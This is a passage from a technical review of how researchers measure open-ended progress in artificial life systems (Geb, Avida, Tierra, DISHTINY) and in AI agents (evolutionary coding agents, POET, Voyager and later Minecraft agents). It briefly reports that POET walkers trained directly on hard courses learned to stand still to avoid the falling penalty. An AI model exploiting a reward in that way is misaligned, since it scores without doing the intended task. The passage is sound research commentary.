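Channon later built the revised test into a longer procedure for detecting the first Tokyo type, the continued production of interesting new kinds of entities and interactions. The procedure has five steps, each using a different method, and a system must pass each step to reach the next. Channon also names five challenges for the field.

1. Compute the basic activity statistics and stop if total activity is bounded. This is cheap because it needs no shadow. Only the biosphere, Geb and Pichler's ecosystem have got through, so the first challenge is to build more systems that do.
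2. Run a shadow, reset it at every snapshot and compute the normalized activity of each component.
3. Classify the long-term behaviour. New activity must stay positive, and both total and median activity must be unbounded. Geb is the only artificial system to have managed this. The second challenge is to build others, and the third is to build one in which people can watch long sequences of increasingly complex behaviours or artifacts evolve.
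4. Enlarge the world repeatedly and check whether diversity and complexity reach a higher ceiling each time. Again only Geb has undergone this step, and the fourth challenge is to find more systems that pass.
5. Work out how quickly complexity grows as the world gets larger. The fifth challenge, which Channon considers the grand one, is to achieve faster growth than Geb's.

"Interesting" is a vague word, so the procedure uses a stipulated definition. An entity is an interesting new kind if it contains a component that has newly passed the threshold for usefulness. Channon acknowledges that this definition omits anything interesting that brings no advantage. The definition also treats a gene that slightly improves an agent's turning the same as one that makes an entirely new strategy possible. The third challenge, looking at what has evolved, is therefore essential because it is the only part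 of the programme that could reveal such a difference.

### Why no finite run is enough

Steps 1 and 3 ask whether a quantity is unbounded, and no finite run can prove that it is. Suppose a process makes one new thing per step at first but can never make more than K things in total. A simple curve with these properties is:

N(t) = K × t / (K + t)

The table compares this curve, with K set at 10,000, with a process that makes one new thing per step forever.

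| Steps | Things made, no ceiling | Things made, ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 9,091 |

Over the first 100 steps, the two curves look like nearly identical straight lines. A longer run would reveal this ceiling, but there could always be a higher one. At step t, the bounded curve is below the straight line by a fraction t / (K + t). If the run lasts T steps and the measurements have a relative error of e, any ceiling above T / e keeps the gap smaller than the error throughout. A run of a million steps with an error of 1% therefore can't rule out a ceiling of 100 million. A flat curve doesn't prove that a ceiling exists either, because the next innovation may take longer to arrive than the experiment lasts.

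Taylor and colleagues suggest fitting bounded and unbounded curves to the data to see which fits better. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes how Wiser and colleagues compared two such curves over 50,000 generations of the *E. coli* experiment. Both curves slow down over time, but only one has an upper limit. Both fitted well, but the unbounded curve fitted much better. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* adds that the unbounded curve, when fitted to only the early data, accurately predicted fitness many generations later.

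Predicting data that weren't used to fit the curve is a much harder test than fitting. It gives strong evidence against a ceiling near the present level, but no evidence about a distant one. The result also depends on the definition of "unbounded". Under Bedau and colleagues' definition, this fitness curve would count as bounded because its growth keeps slowing.

### Making the world larger

Scaling tests change the suspected cause of a plateau, which a longer run cannot do. They rely on David Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability. When a quantity levels off, the experimenter increases the physical limits, such as memory or population size, and checks whether the quantity now levels off at a higher value. If it levels off at the same value, the size of the world was not limiting it.

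In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon varied the length of the grid (10, 20, 40 or 80 squares) and the maximum number of neurons per agent (20, 40, 80 or 160). Channon ran each combination twenty times and measured complexity as the number of different active genes in the most complex agent. Complexity kept rising across the whole range when both limits increased together, but levelled off when only one did.

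Raising only the limit on neurons did not increase complexity, and neither did enlarging only the grid. Channon could therefore reject two explanations for the increase that came from doing both. One was that larger networks merely filled up with useless genes, since the higher neuron limit would then have been enough. The other was that larger populations merely offered more chances of finding an unusually complex agent, since the larger grid would then have been enough.

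However, complexity grew very slowly, with the logarithm of the limits. It rose by slightly less than two genes each time both limits doubled. Channon's fitted line goes from about 10 active genes in the smallest world to about 16 in the largest. Extended to a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, the line reaches only 53. Humans, mice and the worm *C. elegans* each have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the line would reach that number only after more than 10,000 doublings.

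*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this work as evidence that computing power partly limits what artificial life can generate. That is true of Geb, but what Geb generates grows only logarithmically with computing power, so extra computing power adds very little and better designs would help far more.

A scaling test also provides only finite evidence, since the next doubling might fail to increase complexity. Channon recommends stating how far the test went, for instance that complexity rose up to a grid length of 80 with 160 neurons per agent. Larger worlds may also need longer runs to reach their ceilings, so a result may be disappointing only because the experimenter stopped too early.

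### What a sandbox run could establish

Open-ended progress would be harder to show in a language-model agent than in Geb. Geb's agents began with a one-bit genome, so their later strategies had to evolve during the run. A language model could produce something new in every session for a long time by drawing on its training. Its record would then look like the early part of the bounded curve, with K set by that training. One would expect a steady rise over thirty hours on an island with or without a ceiling, so such a rise is hardly any evidence of open-endedness.

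Scaling tests are feasible and would help. An experimenter could double the size of the world, the length of the run and the agent's memory capacity, first separately and then together. The combination matters, as Geb shows, because a larger world may not help an agent that can retrieve only five skills at a time. An experimenter who enlarged only the world might wrongly conclude that the agent could produce nothing new. If only a stronger model raised the ceiling, the model was probably the limit, but it would still be unclear whether the stronger model started with more knowledge or learned more from the world.

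The reset shadow could also solve one problem with building a control for a skill library. An experimenter could copy the agent's library before each session and apply random removals only to the copy. The copy would then start every session with skills that work together, unlike a shadow that had run for months without a reset. But the language model would still select good programs as it wrote them, and random removals cannot undo that selection.

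Language-model agents have one large advantage over Geb because people can read what the agents make. A sequence of programs would come close to meeting Channon's third challenge if each program depended on the last and the later ones did things the model could not do at the start. If the ceiling also rose over several doublings, the two results together would justify saying that progress continued up to a stated run length and world size, but no sandbox experiment could justify the claim without those limits.

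## The MODES measures in Avida

In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, because a test that sorts systems into classes is little help to researchers who want to know whether changing one setting made a simulation more open-ended. They measure four signs of open-endedness separately: change, novelty, complexity and ecology. MODES stands for Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems.

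"The MODES Toolbox" gives two main reasons for not relying on a single yes-or-no test of open-endedness. First, Maley had shown that a dull system can easily reach the top class of the activity statistics. Second, researchers largely agree that nobody is close to building a fully open-ended system, so a yes-or-no test would offer little guidance.

The four measures build on one another. A population cannot produce novelty without changing, and neither complexity nor diversity can grow forever without novelty. Dolson and colleagues would have included major transitions as a fifth measure, but they had no method for calculating it and invited others to propose one.

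The change metric replaces the older idea of cumulative activity, which rises whenever a component merely remains in the population. Channon's switch from the mean to the median reduced this problem but did not remove it. The median still rises if just over half of the components remain unaltered, even though those components contribute nothing to change.

### Keeping only types that leave descendants

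Mutation constantly produces bad variants that soon die out but would dominate all four measures if they were counted. The persistence filter removes most of them. At a chosen moment, the program gives every organism a lineage label, which its offspring inherit. After t generations, the program checks which labels are still present. It counts only the types that founded the surviving lineages, so each measurement is delayed by t generations.

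A filter with a small t removes only harmful mutants. Increasing t also removes neutral mutants, because chance eventually eliminates all but one lineage unless something maintains several. In a well-mixed asexual population of N individuals without selection, reaching a single lineage takes a median of 2N generations and sometimes much longer. Selection shortens this time, and Dolson and colleagues found that a t equal to the population size filtered well enough in Avida.

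The filter is easier to apply than a neutral shadow because it needs only a family tree, not control over which organisms reproduce or die. It is also weaker, because a type can pass by luck. Dolson and colleagues see this mostly as an advantage because random drift is part of evolution. That is reasonable for biology, but a positive score is then not by itself evidence of adaptation.

Dolson and colleagues also filter the genomes. They disable one site at a time, for example by inserting an instruction that does nothing, and measure fitness again. A site is informative if disabling it lowers fitness. They define a type by its informative sites alone, which avoids the problem that hid the loop-unroller in Evita.

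### The four calculations

Let F be the set of types that pass the filter now, F′ the set that passed at the previous measurement, and S the set of types that passed at any earlier measurement.

- Change is the number of types in F that are not in F′.
- Novelty is the number of types in F that are not in S.
- Complexity is the largest number of informative sites in any type in F.
- Ecology is −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the share of type c among the organisms that passed. This is Shannon entropy, which rises with the number of types and with how evenly they share the population.

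For example:

| Step | Persistent types | Change | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | – | – |
| 2 | B, C, D | 1 (D) | 1 (D) |
| 3 | A, B, D | 1 (A) | 0 |

At step 3, A counts as a change because it was missing at step 2, but it is not novel because it had already passed at step 1. Disappearances add nothing to either score. If the population alternated between the last two sets forever, it would keep scoring one for change and zero for novelty, so comparing the two scores can reveal a cycle.

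Suppose half of the organisms at step 3 belong to A and a quarter each to B and D. Ecology is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Equal shares would give the maximum for three types, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Shares of 98%, 1% and 1% would give only about 0.16 bits. If the three types had 8, 11 and 9 informative sites, complexity would be 11, the highest of the three.

Complexity cannot exceed the length of the genome, and ecology in a population of 200 cannot exceed log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The formulas for all four properties count only what has already happened. Dolson and colleagues call the properties "potentials", and Packard and colleagues go too far in describing them as estimates of how much evolutionary space is still available.

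### Nine versions of an NK landscape

Dolson and colleagues first tried the measures on NK landscapes, which assign a fitness to every string of N bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its value and the values of the K bits after it. Raising K turns a smooth landscape with few peaks into a rugged one with many.

The baseline had 20 bits, a K of 3, a population of 200 and a mutation rate of 5% per bit. Eight other treatments each altered one thing:

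- more ruggedness (a K of 10)
- longer genomes (100 bits)
- a lower or a higher mutation rate (0.5% or 10%)
- a smaller or a larger population (20 or 1,000)
- a switch between two landscapes every 500 generations
- fitness sharing, which penalizes organisms for resembling others

In the baseline, change fell close to zero and novelty had stopped in all but one run by the end, as expected for a population stuck on a peak. A higher mutation rate, a smaller population and fitness sharing each raised change. But only the higher mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end, so Dolson and colleagues concluded that populations in the other two conditions were cycling through old types. Switching landscapes caused bursts of change that soon faded.

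Complexity rose to the length of the genome in most treatments and stopped there. On any peak, every single-bit change lowers fitness, so complexity was the same on high and low peaks. Ecology was clearly above the baseline only under fitness sharing, the one treatment that rewards being rare.

Ranked by novelty alone, the high-mutation treatment would be the most open-ended of the nine, although much of what it produced was noise. Dolson and colleagues attribute its novelty to drift, which kept new lineages alive long enough to pass the filter. The treatment also caused by far the largest loss of complexity.

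### Avida with and without tasks

Avida's organisms are self-copying programs that compete for space. Dolson and colleagues ran Avida in two environments, an empty one and one called Logic 9. In the empty environment, organisms gain only by copying themselves more efficiently. In Logic 9, they get extra processor time for performing logic operations. The populations were 500, 1,000 and 2,000, with 30 runs for each combination of environment and population size.

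Complexity rose quickly in the empty environment, then fell and levelled off because shorter code copies faster, whereas in Logic 9 it was still rising at the end. Change averaged about one in the empty environment, because only one fitter type can usually take over at a time. It was somewhat higher in Logic 9, where rival lineages remained competitive with each other for longer. Novelty declined slowly as improvements became harder to find, and it was almost as high as change, so there was little cycling. Ecology stayed low throughout.

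These results are good checks that the measures behave sensibly in systems researchers already understood. They are weaker evidence that the measures can detect open-endedness, because complexity kept rising where the experimenters had supplied a list of tasks, and the rise may well stop once the organisms have mastered the list.

### Counting the parts of a genome that matter

The count of informative sites is a rough version of an older idea. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, treat complexity as the information about the environment that a genome stores, and estimate it from how freely each site can vary. In Tierra, which has 32 different instructions, Standish gives a formula for this estimate:

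C = ℓ − (log₃₂ n₁ + log₃₂ n₂ + … + log₃₂ n_ℓ)

Here ℓ is the program's length and nᵢ is the number of instructions that could occupy site i without changing the program's behaviour. A site adds 1 to the total if only one instruction preserves the behaviour, 0.6 if four do, and 0 if all 32 do.

Adding up sites ignores how they interact, so Standish also estimated complexity from whole programs. The fewer programs behave the same way as a given one, the more complex it is. For example, if 32²⁰ of the 32⁸⁰ possible 80-instruction programs behave identically, each has a complexity of 60 instructions.

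Standish tested which programs from the run behaved identically by pitting them against each other in pairs, and found 26 distinct types. Standish then searched the variants of each type, usually up to two mutations away. The search took nearly eight years of processor time, while counting the sites that mattered took about three hours. The full measure was never more than 58% higher than the simple count. Like the simple count, it was lower for the late program (about 34) than for the ancestor (about 70).

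That agreement supports using counts that need little computation, but only in Tierra. *Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity* (2024) describes sites that single knock-outs miss, either because their effects are too small to detect or because another site does the same job. If a program contains two copies of a routine, disabling either one changes nothing, so neither is counted. Dolson and colleagues concede that fragile genomes may therefore look more complex than robust ones. Disabling sites in pairs would catch simple cases of redundancy, but a genome of 100 instructions has 4,950 pairs to test.

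### Ten body forms in DISHTINY

Separate measures are useful only if they can give different results. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) looked for such differences in DISHTINY, a simulation of multicellular life. Cells on a grid gather resources and reproduce, and they can keep their offspring in a group. Members of a group gather resources faster, up to a group size of 12.

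Moreno and colleagues let 40 populations evolve for 101 sessions of three hours each, then chose one with an unusual, lopsided body form. After each session, they took the most common genome from one of that population's two strains. They recorded how it grew, and they disabled its instructions one at a time to see which ones affected fitness. They also made it compete 20 times against its strain's population from the previous session.

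They found ten distinct body forms. In the 100 comparisons between sessions, the later genome was clearly fitter in 57, clearly less fit in 20 and neither in 23. Novelty, complexity and adaptation sometimes rose together, but often they did not:

- One new body form arrived with a jump from 25 to 43 instructions that mattered to fitness.
- In an earlier session the number rose from 11 to 27 while the body form stayed the same.
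- Another new form arrived with a fall from more than 30 such instructions to fewer than 10. A later specimen of that form was nevertheless fitter than its predecessors in every test.

Even measures of complexity gave conflicting results. The lopsided form interacted with its surroundings in 17 ways, compared with 6 for the form seen one session earlier, but it had 12 fewer instructions that affected fitness. The gap between fitness and behaviour was even bigger. The number of instructions that affected fitness peaked at 48, while the number that affected behaviour at all reached about 700 in some late genomes. Scores from Standish's test in Tierra and the MODES test are therefore not directly comparable, because the first was based on behaviour and the second is based on fitness.

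Fitness also depended on which strains were present. In four sessions, the later population did worse than the earlier one when only those two competed, but better when the other strain was also present.

This is strong evidence that the three properties can diverge. It does not show how often they do, because Moreno and colleagues studied one population and picked it for its appearance. The simulation also slowed by about 77% during the experiment, so later competitions covered fewer updates and may have missed small effects. They note that this could explain part of a late decline in complexity.

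### Whether MODES fits only Avida

Researchers have applied MODES measures outside Avida, including to NK landscapes, and Moreno and colleagues used a close relative of the complexity measure in DISHTINY. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have applied the toolbox to a range of self-modifying systems, including ecologies and major transitions. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues are therefore wrong, if taken literally, when they claim in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* that some MODES measures, which they do not specify, make sense only in Avida.

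An early version of the measures also worked in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that must find a matching background before they can reproduce. Soros counted species by their colouring and measured complexity by the number of elements in an organism's control network. Removing any of three suspected requirements for open-endedness, including the need to find a match, ended change and novelty.

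But the charge has some merit. The full procedure requires parents and offspring, a genome whose parts can be disabled, and some measure of fitness. Soros had to replace several of these definitions with system-specific ones, and the more of them a researcher replaces, the less comparable the scores are with Avida's.

### Omega, a single number for recurring states

In December 2025, López-Díaz and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no genomes, components or neutral shadow. It is called omega, and for a run of T steps it is:

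Ω(T) = (d₁k₁ + d₂k₂ + … + d_m k_m) / T²

Each term describes an episode in which the system revisits earlier states. The cycle length, k, is the number of steps between the first visit to a state and the return to it. The episode's duration, d, runs from that return until the system reaches a state it has never visited. The number of episodes is m.

Omega is meant to be low for systems that freeze and for systems that produce only noise. A system frozen in one state for 1,000 steps scores about 1,000 × 1 / 1,000², or 0.001. For pure noise, López-Díaz and colleagues treat every state as a cycle of length one that lasts one step, which also gives 0.001. Both scores shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

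López-Díaz and colleagues tested omega on random Boolean networks, which are on-off switches that control one another by fixed rules. They ran each 100-switch network for a million steps. When all switches updated together and each had few inputs, networks that occasionally changed to a different set of rules scored highest. That advantage disappeared when the wiring was uneven and random groups of switches updated at each step.

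Omega has a serious weakness over short runs, because it can score a system that repeats one cycle higher than a system that switches to a new one. A system that spends 500 steps in a cycle of 100 states and then 500 steps in a different cycle of the same length scores about 0.08, because the first lap of each cycle does not count. A system that repeats a single cycle of 300 states for all 1,000 steps scores 0.21. Longer runs reduce this problem, but in any finite set of states omega eventually falls to zero whatever the system does. López-Díaz and colleagues accept this and present omega as a description of a limited period.

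They also acknowledge that their implementation fixes the variables in advance, so it cannot detect an evolutionary event that adds new ones. A more basic obstacle for a language-model agent is that its files and conversation history almost never return to exactly the same state, so omega would be close to zero unless somebody grouped similar states. The result would then depend on the grouping, much as activity statistics depend on the choice of components.

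### Language models that evolve programs

The MODES measures require a record of ancestry, which most records of language-model agents lack. Evolutionary coding systems do keep one. In these systems, a language model rewrites a program, an evaluator scores the result, and the system decides which programs to rewrite next. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected 121 runs from four such systems, with five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs. These runs can be used to test whether the MODES calculations transfer to such systems, but not to study what an agent does without a goal, because every run had a task.

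The lineages were short, with a median of six steps from a run's starting point to its best program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

The models also brought back lines that had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In the median run, these made up about 30% of the lines the models added, and they had typically been deleted five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the returning lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the share also counts lines that returned with different numbers or with changed comments or spacing. The share of exact repeats may therefore be lower.

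Much of the remaining change was minor. The most common edits adjusted numbers. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm were rarer and more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took 15 programs from the middle of runs and let a standard optimizer try 24 settings of their numbers. For 13 of the programs, the result matched or beat the best program of the whole run.

Pelleriti and colleagues did not calculate the MODES measures, but they stored enough to judge each one: the full text of each program, its parents, its score and what is needed to run it again.

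- **The persistence filter** would work only in a weak form. A t equal to the population size makes no sense when successful lineages are four to six steps deep, though a t of one or two would still remove programs that led nowhere. The filter would also have to check for descendants, because an archive can keep an old program indefinitely without anyone building on it.
- **Change and novelty** are easy to calculate once someone has decided what counts as the same program. When Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts behind 36 improvements, they almost never got the same text again, yet the new programs had a median of 76% of the original score. If a type is an exact text, nearly every surviving program is novel. If it is a single line, much of the novelty disappears. Ignoring numbers when comparing programs would be a sensible start.
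- **Complexity** would require running programs again with parts disabled, which the record allows. Deleting one line often stops a program from running at all, so almost every line would look essential. Disabling whole functions would be more informative. Program length is a poor substitute, as Tierra showed, and in competitive programming it hardly changed anyway.
- **Ecology** is the least convincing. If an archive holds one copy of each program, all shares are equal and the entropy is just the logarithm of the number of programs. Grouping programs by method would give a more useful figure, but it would measure the variety in an archive, since the programs do not live off or compete with one another as organisms do.

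A control for chance is easier to build here than for a skill library. An experimenter can keep the language model and accept every valid change regardless of score. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) did this in *Mutation Without Variation*, running chains of 300 changes to programs in a small language for steering agents around a grid. Two programs counted as having the same structure if they differed only in details such as which direction they checked or which action they took. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. An ordinary random mutation operator showed no comparable convergence in the same language, so the language was large enough to allow variety.

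This is the opposite of what one would expect in Avida or an NK landscape, where random mutation produces spurious novelty. Without selection, a language model may instead keep returning to a few familiar structures. If change stays high in a coding run while novelty fades, selection may not be the cause, and only a comparison with such a control would show whether it is.

The complexity measure is also hard to apply to sandbox agents. Where a system defines no fitness, Dolson and colleagues recommend using the average number of offspring instead, but a single agent that writes notes and programs has no offspring. A researcher could delete one of the agent's skills and test what it can no longer do, but would then have to choose the test tasks, and the environment was designed not to have any. The change and novelty measures don't require choosing tasks, and they could apply wherever artifacts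 descend from earlier ones, as in TerraLingua, a society of language-model agents. But descent, like persistence in a skill library, doesn't show that an artifact is useful, because a useless note can be copied again and again.

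## Counting first achievements in POET and Voyager

The novelty score in MODES counts types that have never appeared before, but it needs a family tree to exclude failures. Two machine learning systems, POET and Voyager, are instead scored by counting new things only once an agent has achieved them. POET invents obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them, and its later version counts the new courses that a walker solves. Voyager is a Minecraft agent that sets its own tasks, and its developers counted the different items it obtained. Researchers still score Minecraft agents this way in 2026.

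### Courses and walkers that develop together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) designed Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) to create problems and solve them at the same time. Each course has its own two-legged walker, and a small neural network drives the walker's hips and knees. A run begins with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps.

1. **Create courses.** POET takes a course whose walker already scores at least 200 points and randomly changes some of the numbers that describe it, such as the width of its gaps or the height of its stumps. It keeps the new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 points there, which rules out courses that are hopeless or trivial. The most novel candidates get priority.
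2. **Train walkers.** Each walker practises on its own course. It gains points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling.
3. **Swap walkers.** POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

A walker solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

The detours were important. Wang, Lehman and colleagues trained new walkers directly on three hard courses that POET had created and solved, with five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

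### What the POET count requires

Most of the same team returned a year later with a better version of the system and a way to measure its progress. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, call the measure the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates the course, it is neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers that the run has produced so far, including retired ones.
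- A walker eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes courses that look new but would be easy for an earlier walker. The second excludes impossible courses, so the system gets no credit for generating random obstacles.

A separate test of novelty decides which courses enter the population in the first place. The original POET compared the numbers that described the courses. Enhanced POET compares how the courses rank the walkers, on the theory that a new kind of challenge should favour different walkers. For example, suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on flat ground, but in the order C, A, B among tall stumps, because C walks with one leg raised. Enhanced POET converts ranks to numbers between −0.5 and 0.5:

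| Course | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Tall stumps | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The distance between the two courses is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22. A course that looked nothing like flat ground but ranked the agents in the same order would be at distance zero from it. A course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours, among both active and retired courses. This method works in any domain where agents can be ranked, whereas the original one needed a hand-designed list of features.

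Wang, Lehman and colleagues ran each version five times for 60,000 rounds and compared the median counts. The counts rose at a similar rate at first, but the original POET's flattened after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count kept rising almost in a straight line, slowing slightly after 30,000 rounds because walkers needed more training to master the harder courses.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues attribute the plateau to the way the original POET encodes its courses. The encoding has a few kinds of obstacle, each with a fixed maximum, so POET gradually runs out of new courses. Enhanced POET generates the ground with a neural network that can grow more complex, and in theory it can produce any landscape. The explanation is convincing, although Enhanced POET also changed the novelty test and the rule for swapping walkers. When the researchers tried the new novelty test with the old encoding,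 it produced the same range of courses and needed 82% more computation, so the new test alone probably did not cause the improvement.

A rising count was also evidence that achievements were getting harder. Wang, Lehman and colleagues picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late parts of five runs and gave two standard training methods as much computation on each course as POET had used. The methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. Geb's rising activity never had an outside check of this kind. However, POET's walkers tend to specialize, so the count describes what the whole collection can do and can keep rising even if no single walker becomes more capable overall.

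### How Voyager sets itself tasks

In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to a language model, GPT-4, playing Minecraft. Players of the game gather materials and turn them into tools, which let them gather better materials. Voyager plays by using GPT-4 to write programs that control a Minecraft character through a software library called Mineflayer.

1. **Propose a task.** GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's inventory and surroundings, along with the tasks it has completed and failed. It then suggests the next one, such as mining three pieces of iron ore. The prompt gives the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible.
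2. **Write a program.** GPT-4 writes code for the task and runs it in the game. It can revise the code in response to errors and messages from the game, for up to four rounds in total.
3. **Check the result.** Another instance of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has succeeded, mostly by looking at the inventory.
4. **Store the skill.** Successful programs go into a skill library. When a new task comes up, Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit it best, and GPT-4 can build on them.

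Voyager's prompt forbids building tasks because GPT-4 received only text and could not see whether a structure was finished. Much of what people do in Minecraft therefore could not add to the score.

### Items, distance and tools

Wang, Xie and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of prompting each time. They compared it with three methods for language-model agents, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds self-criticism, and AutoGPT breaks a goal into smaller ones. The task for all three was to explore and get as many items as possible.

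| Measure | Voyager | AutoGPT | Reflexion | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct items in each run | 63, 58, 67 | 11, 22, 25 | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Rounds to a wooden tool | 6 | 92 | never | never |
| Rounds to a stone tool | 11 | 94 | never | never |
| Rounds to an iron tool | 21 | 135 | never | never |
| Rounds to a diamond tool | 102, in one run of three | never | never | never |

Voyager averaged 63 items, 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT. It also reached its first wooden tool 15.3 times as fast, but that figure is very imprecise because AutoGPT's average of 92 rounds had a standard deviation of 72 over only three runs. The gap in items is much clearer, since Voyager's worst run had more than twice as many as AutoGPT's best.

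Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. Distance is a poor measure of discovery, because an agent could score very well by walking in a straight line and ignoring everything it passed.

The item count fell by 93% when Voyager received random tasks and by 73% without the check on results. Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with the weaker GPT-3.5. A high count is therefore not evidence of learning, because a better language model collects more items from the start, whether or not it learns anything in the game.

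A smaller experiment tested learning more directly. Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. With its skill library, Voyager succeeded every time and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it failed once in twelve attempts and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every time on its own but succeeded in four of twelve attempts with Voyager's library. This is evidence of capability growth, though limited, because the agents started with the same resources and differed only in what they had stored.

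### Minecraft agents by 2026

Later agents have gone further. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, and left them to plan and divide the work. The team had iron tools after 14 minutes, entered the dragon's dimension after 13 and a half hours, and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. By then the agents had written 2,783 programs and died 605 times. No AI agents had previously completed Minecraft from start to finish on their own.

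This was a single run with an assigned goal, so it shows how capable the agents were, not what they would have chosen to do. The team also completed all thirteen steps that Faldor and colleagues timed, from bare hands to the dragon, so it could not score any higher by playing longer.

Newer models do not automatically do better in older systems. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) replaced GPT-4 with the later GPT-4o and changed Voyager's prompts as little as possible. The agent took 11 rounds to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 to make a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 in the original. They suspect that the prompts suited GPT-4 better. Milestone times therefore depend on both the model and its prompts, so it is risky to compare models using times from different systems.

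The agent could also see screenshots and set itself building tasks. It completed an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 rounds. This count didn't require a list of possible structures beforehand, but somebody still had to decide which ones were different. The agent also sometimes misjudged its own success. In a separate test with five set structures, it approved four of its ten pyramids, and only two of them were correct.

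Another problem is that standard Minecraft tools do some of the searching for the agent. When an agent calls a function to mine diamond ore, the function searches all the nearby terrain the game has loaded, including ore buried in solid rock. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools with ones limited to what the agent had seen or touched. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the ordinary tools, but in only 32% to 40% with the restricted ones.

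Yi and colleagues also asked agents to collect as many different items as possible. The ordinary tools raised the number of items that depend on underground resources by 27% to 93%, but the number of items gathered at the surface by only 7% to 15%. Voyager used the ordinary tools, so its count includes items that its software located. The Gemini team also played through Mineflayer, so this kind of software help may explain some of its speed.

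### Why the curves flatten

*Project Sid* (2024), a study of Minecraft societies, puts the number of items in the game at about 1,000. No agent can obtain more than that, so every curve of distinct items must eventually flatten. It starts to bend long before the end. If each attempt produced a random item from a list of N, and the agent already had d of them, the next attempt would produce a new one with probability:

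1 − d / N

An agent with 500 of 1,000 items would then make discoveries at half its original rate, even if it were just as capable as before. In practice, agents find common items first and take longer to find rare ones, so the curve flattens sooner.

A curve can also flatten because the agent has reached its limit, even when many items remain on the list. Without its skill library, Voyager tended to level off late in a run, when it had found only a small fraction of the items in the game. The original POET also levelled off, but because the supply of new courses was limited. The two plateaus would look the same on a graph, but an experimenter could tell them apart by adding new items to the game and seeing whether a stalled agent begins to find them.

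A larger map would not help much, because it would have more land but the same items. Adding variants raises the maximum score without adding much to discover. In one run, Voyager got three points for spruce, birch and oak planks. Yi and colleagues also count wood and colour variants separately, although they reached the same conclusions after merging them.

POET's maximum count is harder to find because nobody has a list of all possible courses. Wang, Lehman and colleagues still expected Enhanced POET's count to flatten eventually, since their walker could physically cross only so much terrain. They argue that the algorithm itself has no limit, but nobody can confirm this in a world with limits. The same question arises with milestones in the factory-building game Factorio and the list of activities on Cloos and colleagues' island, where a count could stop rising because the agent can do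 no more or because the list has no items left.

Like the activity statistics, counts of firsts ignore quantity, so an agent could gather a large stockpile without raising its item count. An agent also keeps its point for an item after losing it.

### Recipes the model already knew

Language models are trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, and Wang, Xie and colleagues deliberately relied on this. They note that Voyager could look up a Minecraft wiki but barely needed to, because GPT-3.5 already had good knowledge of the game. When Voyager makes its first iron pickaxe, it has usually found a way to carry out a recipe learned in training, rather than discovered that iron and sticks make a pickaxe.

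Voyager did more than recall recipes. GPT-4 sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The game rejected these attempts, and the errors gave the model information about this particular world. The programs in the skill library were also new, even when GPT-4 already knew the recipes. But the item count gives one point for each new item, whether it came from a remembered recipe, a corrected guess or a discovery.

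The source of an agent's knowledge matters little if the score is meant to measure what the agent can do in Minecraft, and defeating the dragon is excellent evidence of that ability. But success in Minecraft is very little evidence that an agent would keep finding things out in an unfamiliar world, because the game is one of the best documented ever made.

### Curiosity, recognition and efficiency

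Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, divide the discovery of a tool into parts that can be measured separately. They define the following probabilities:

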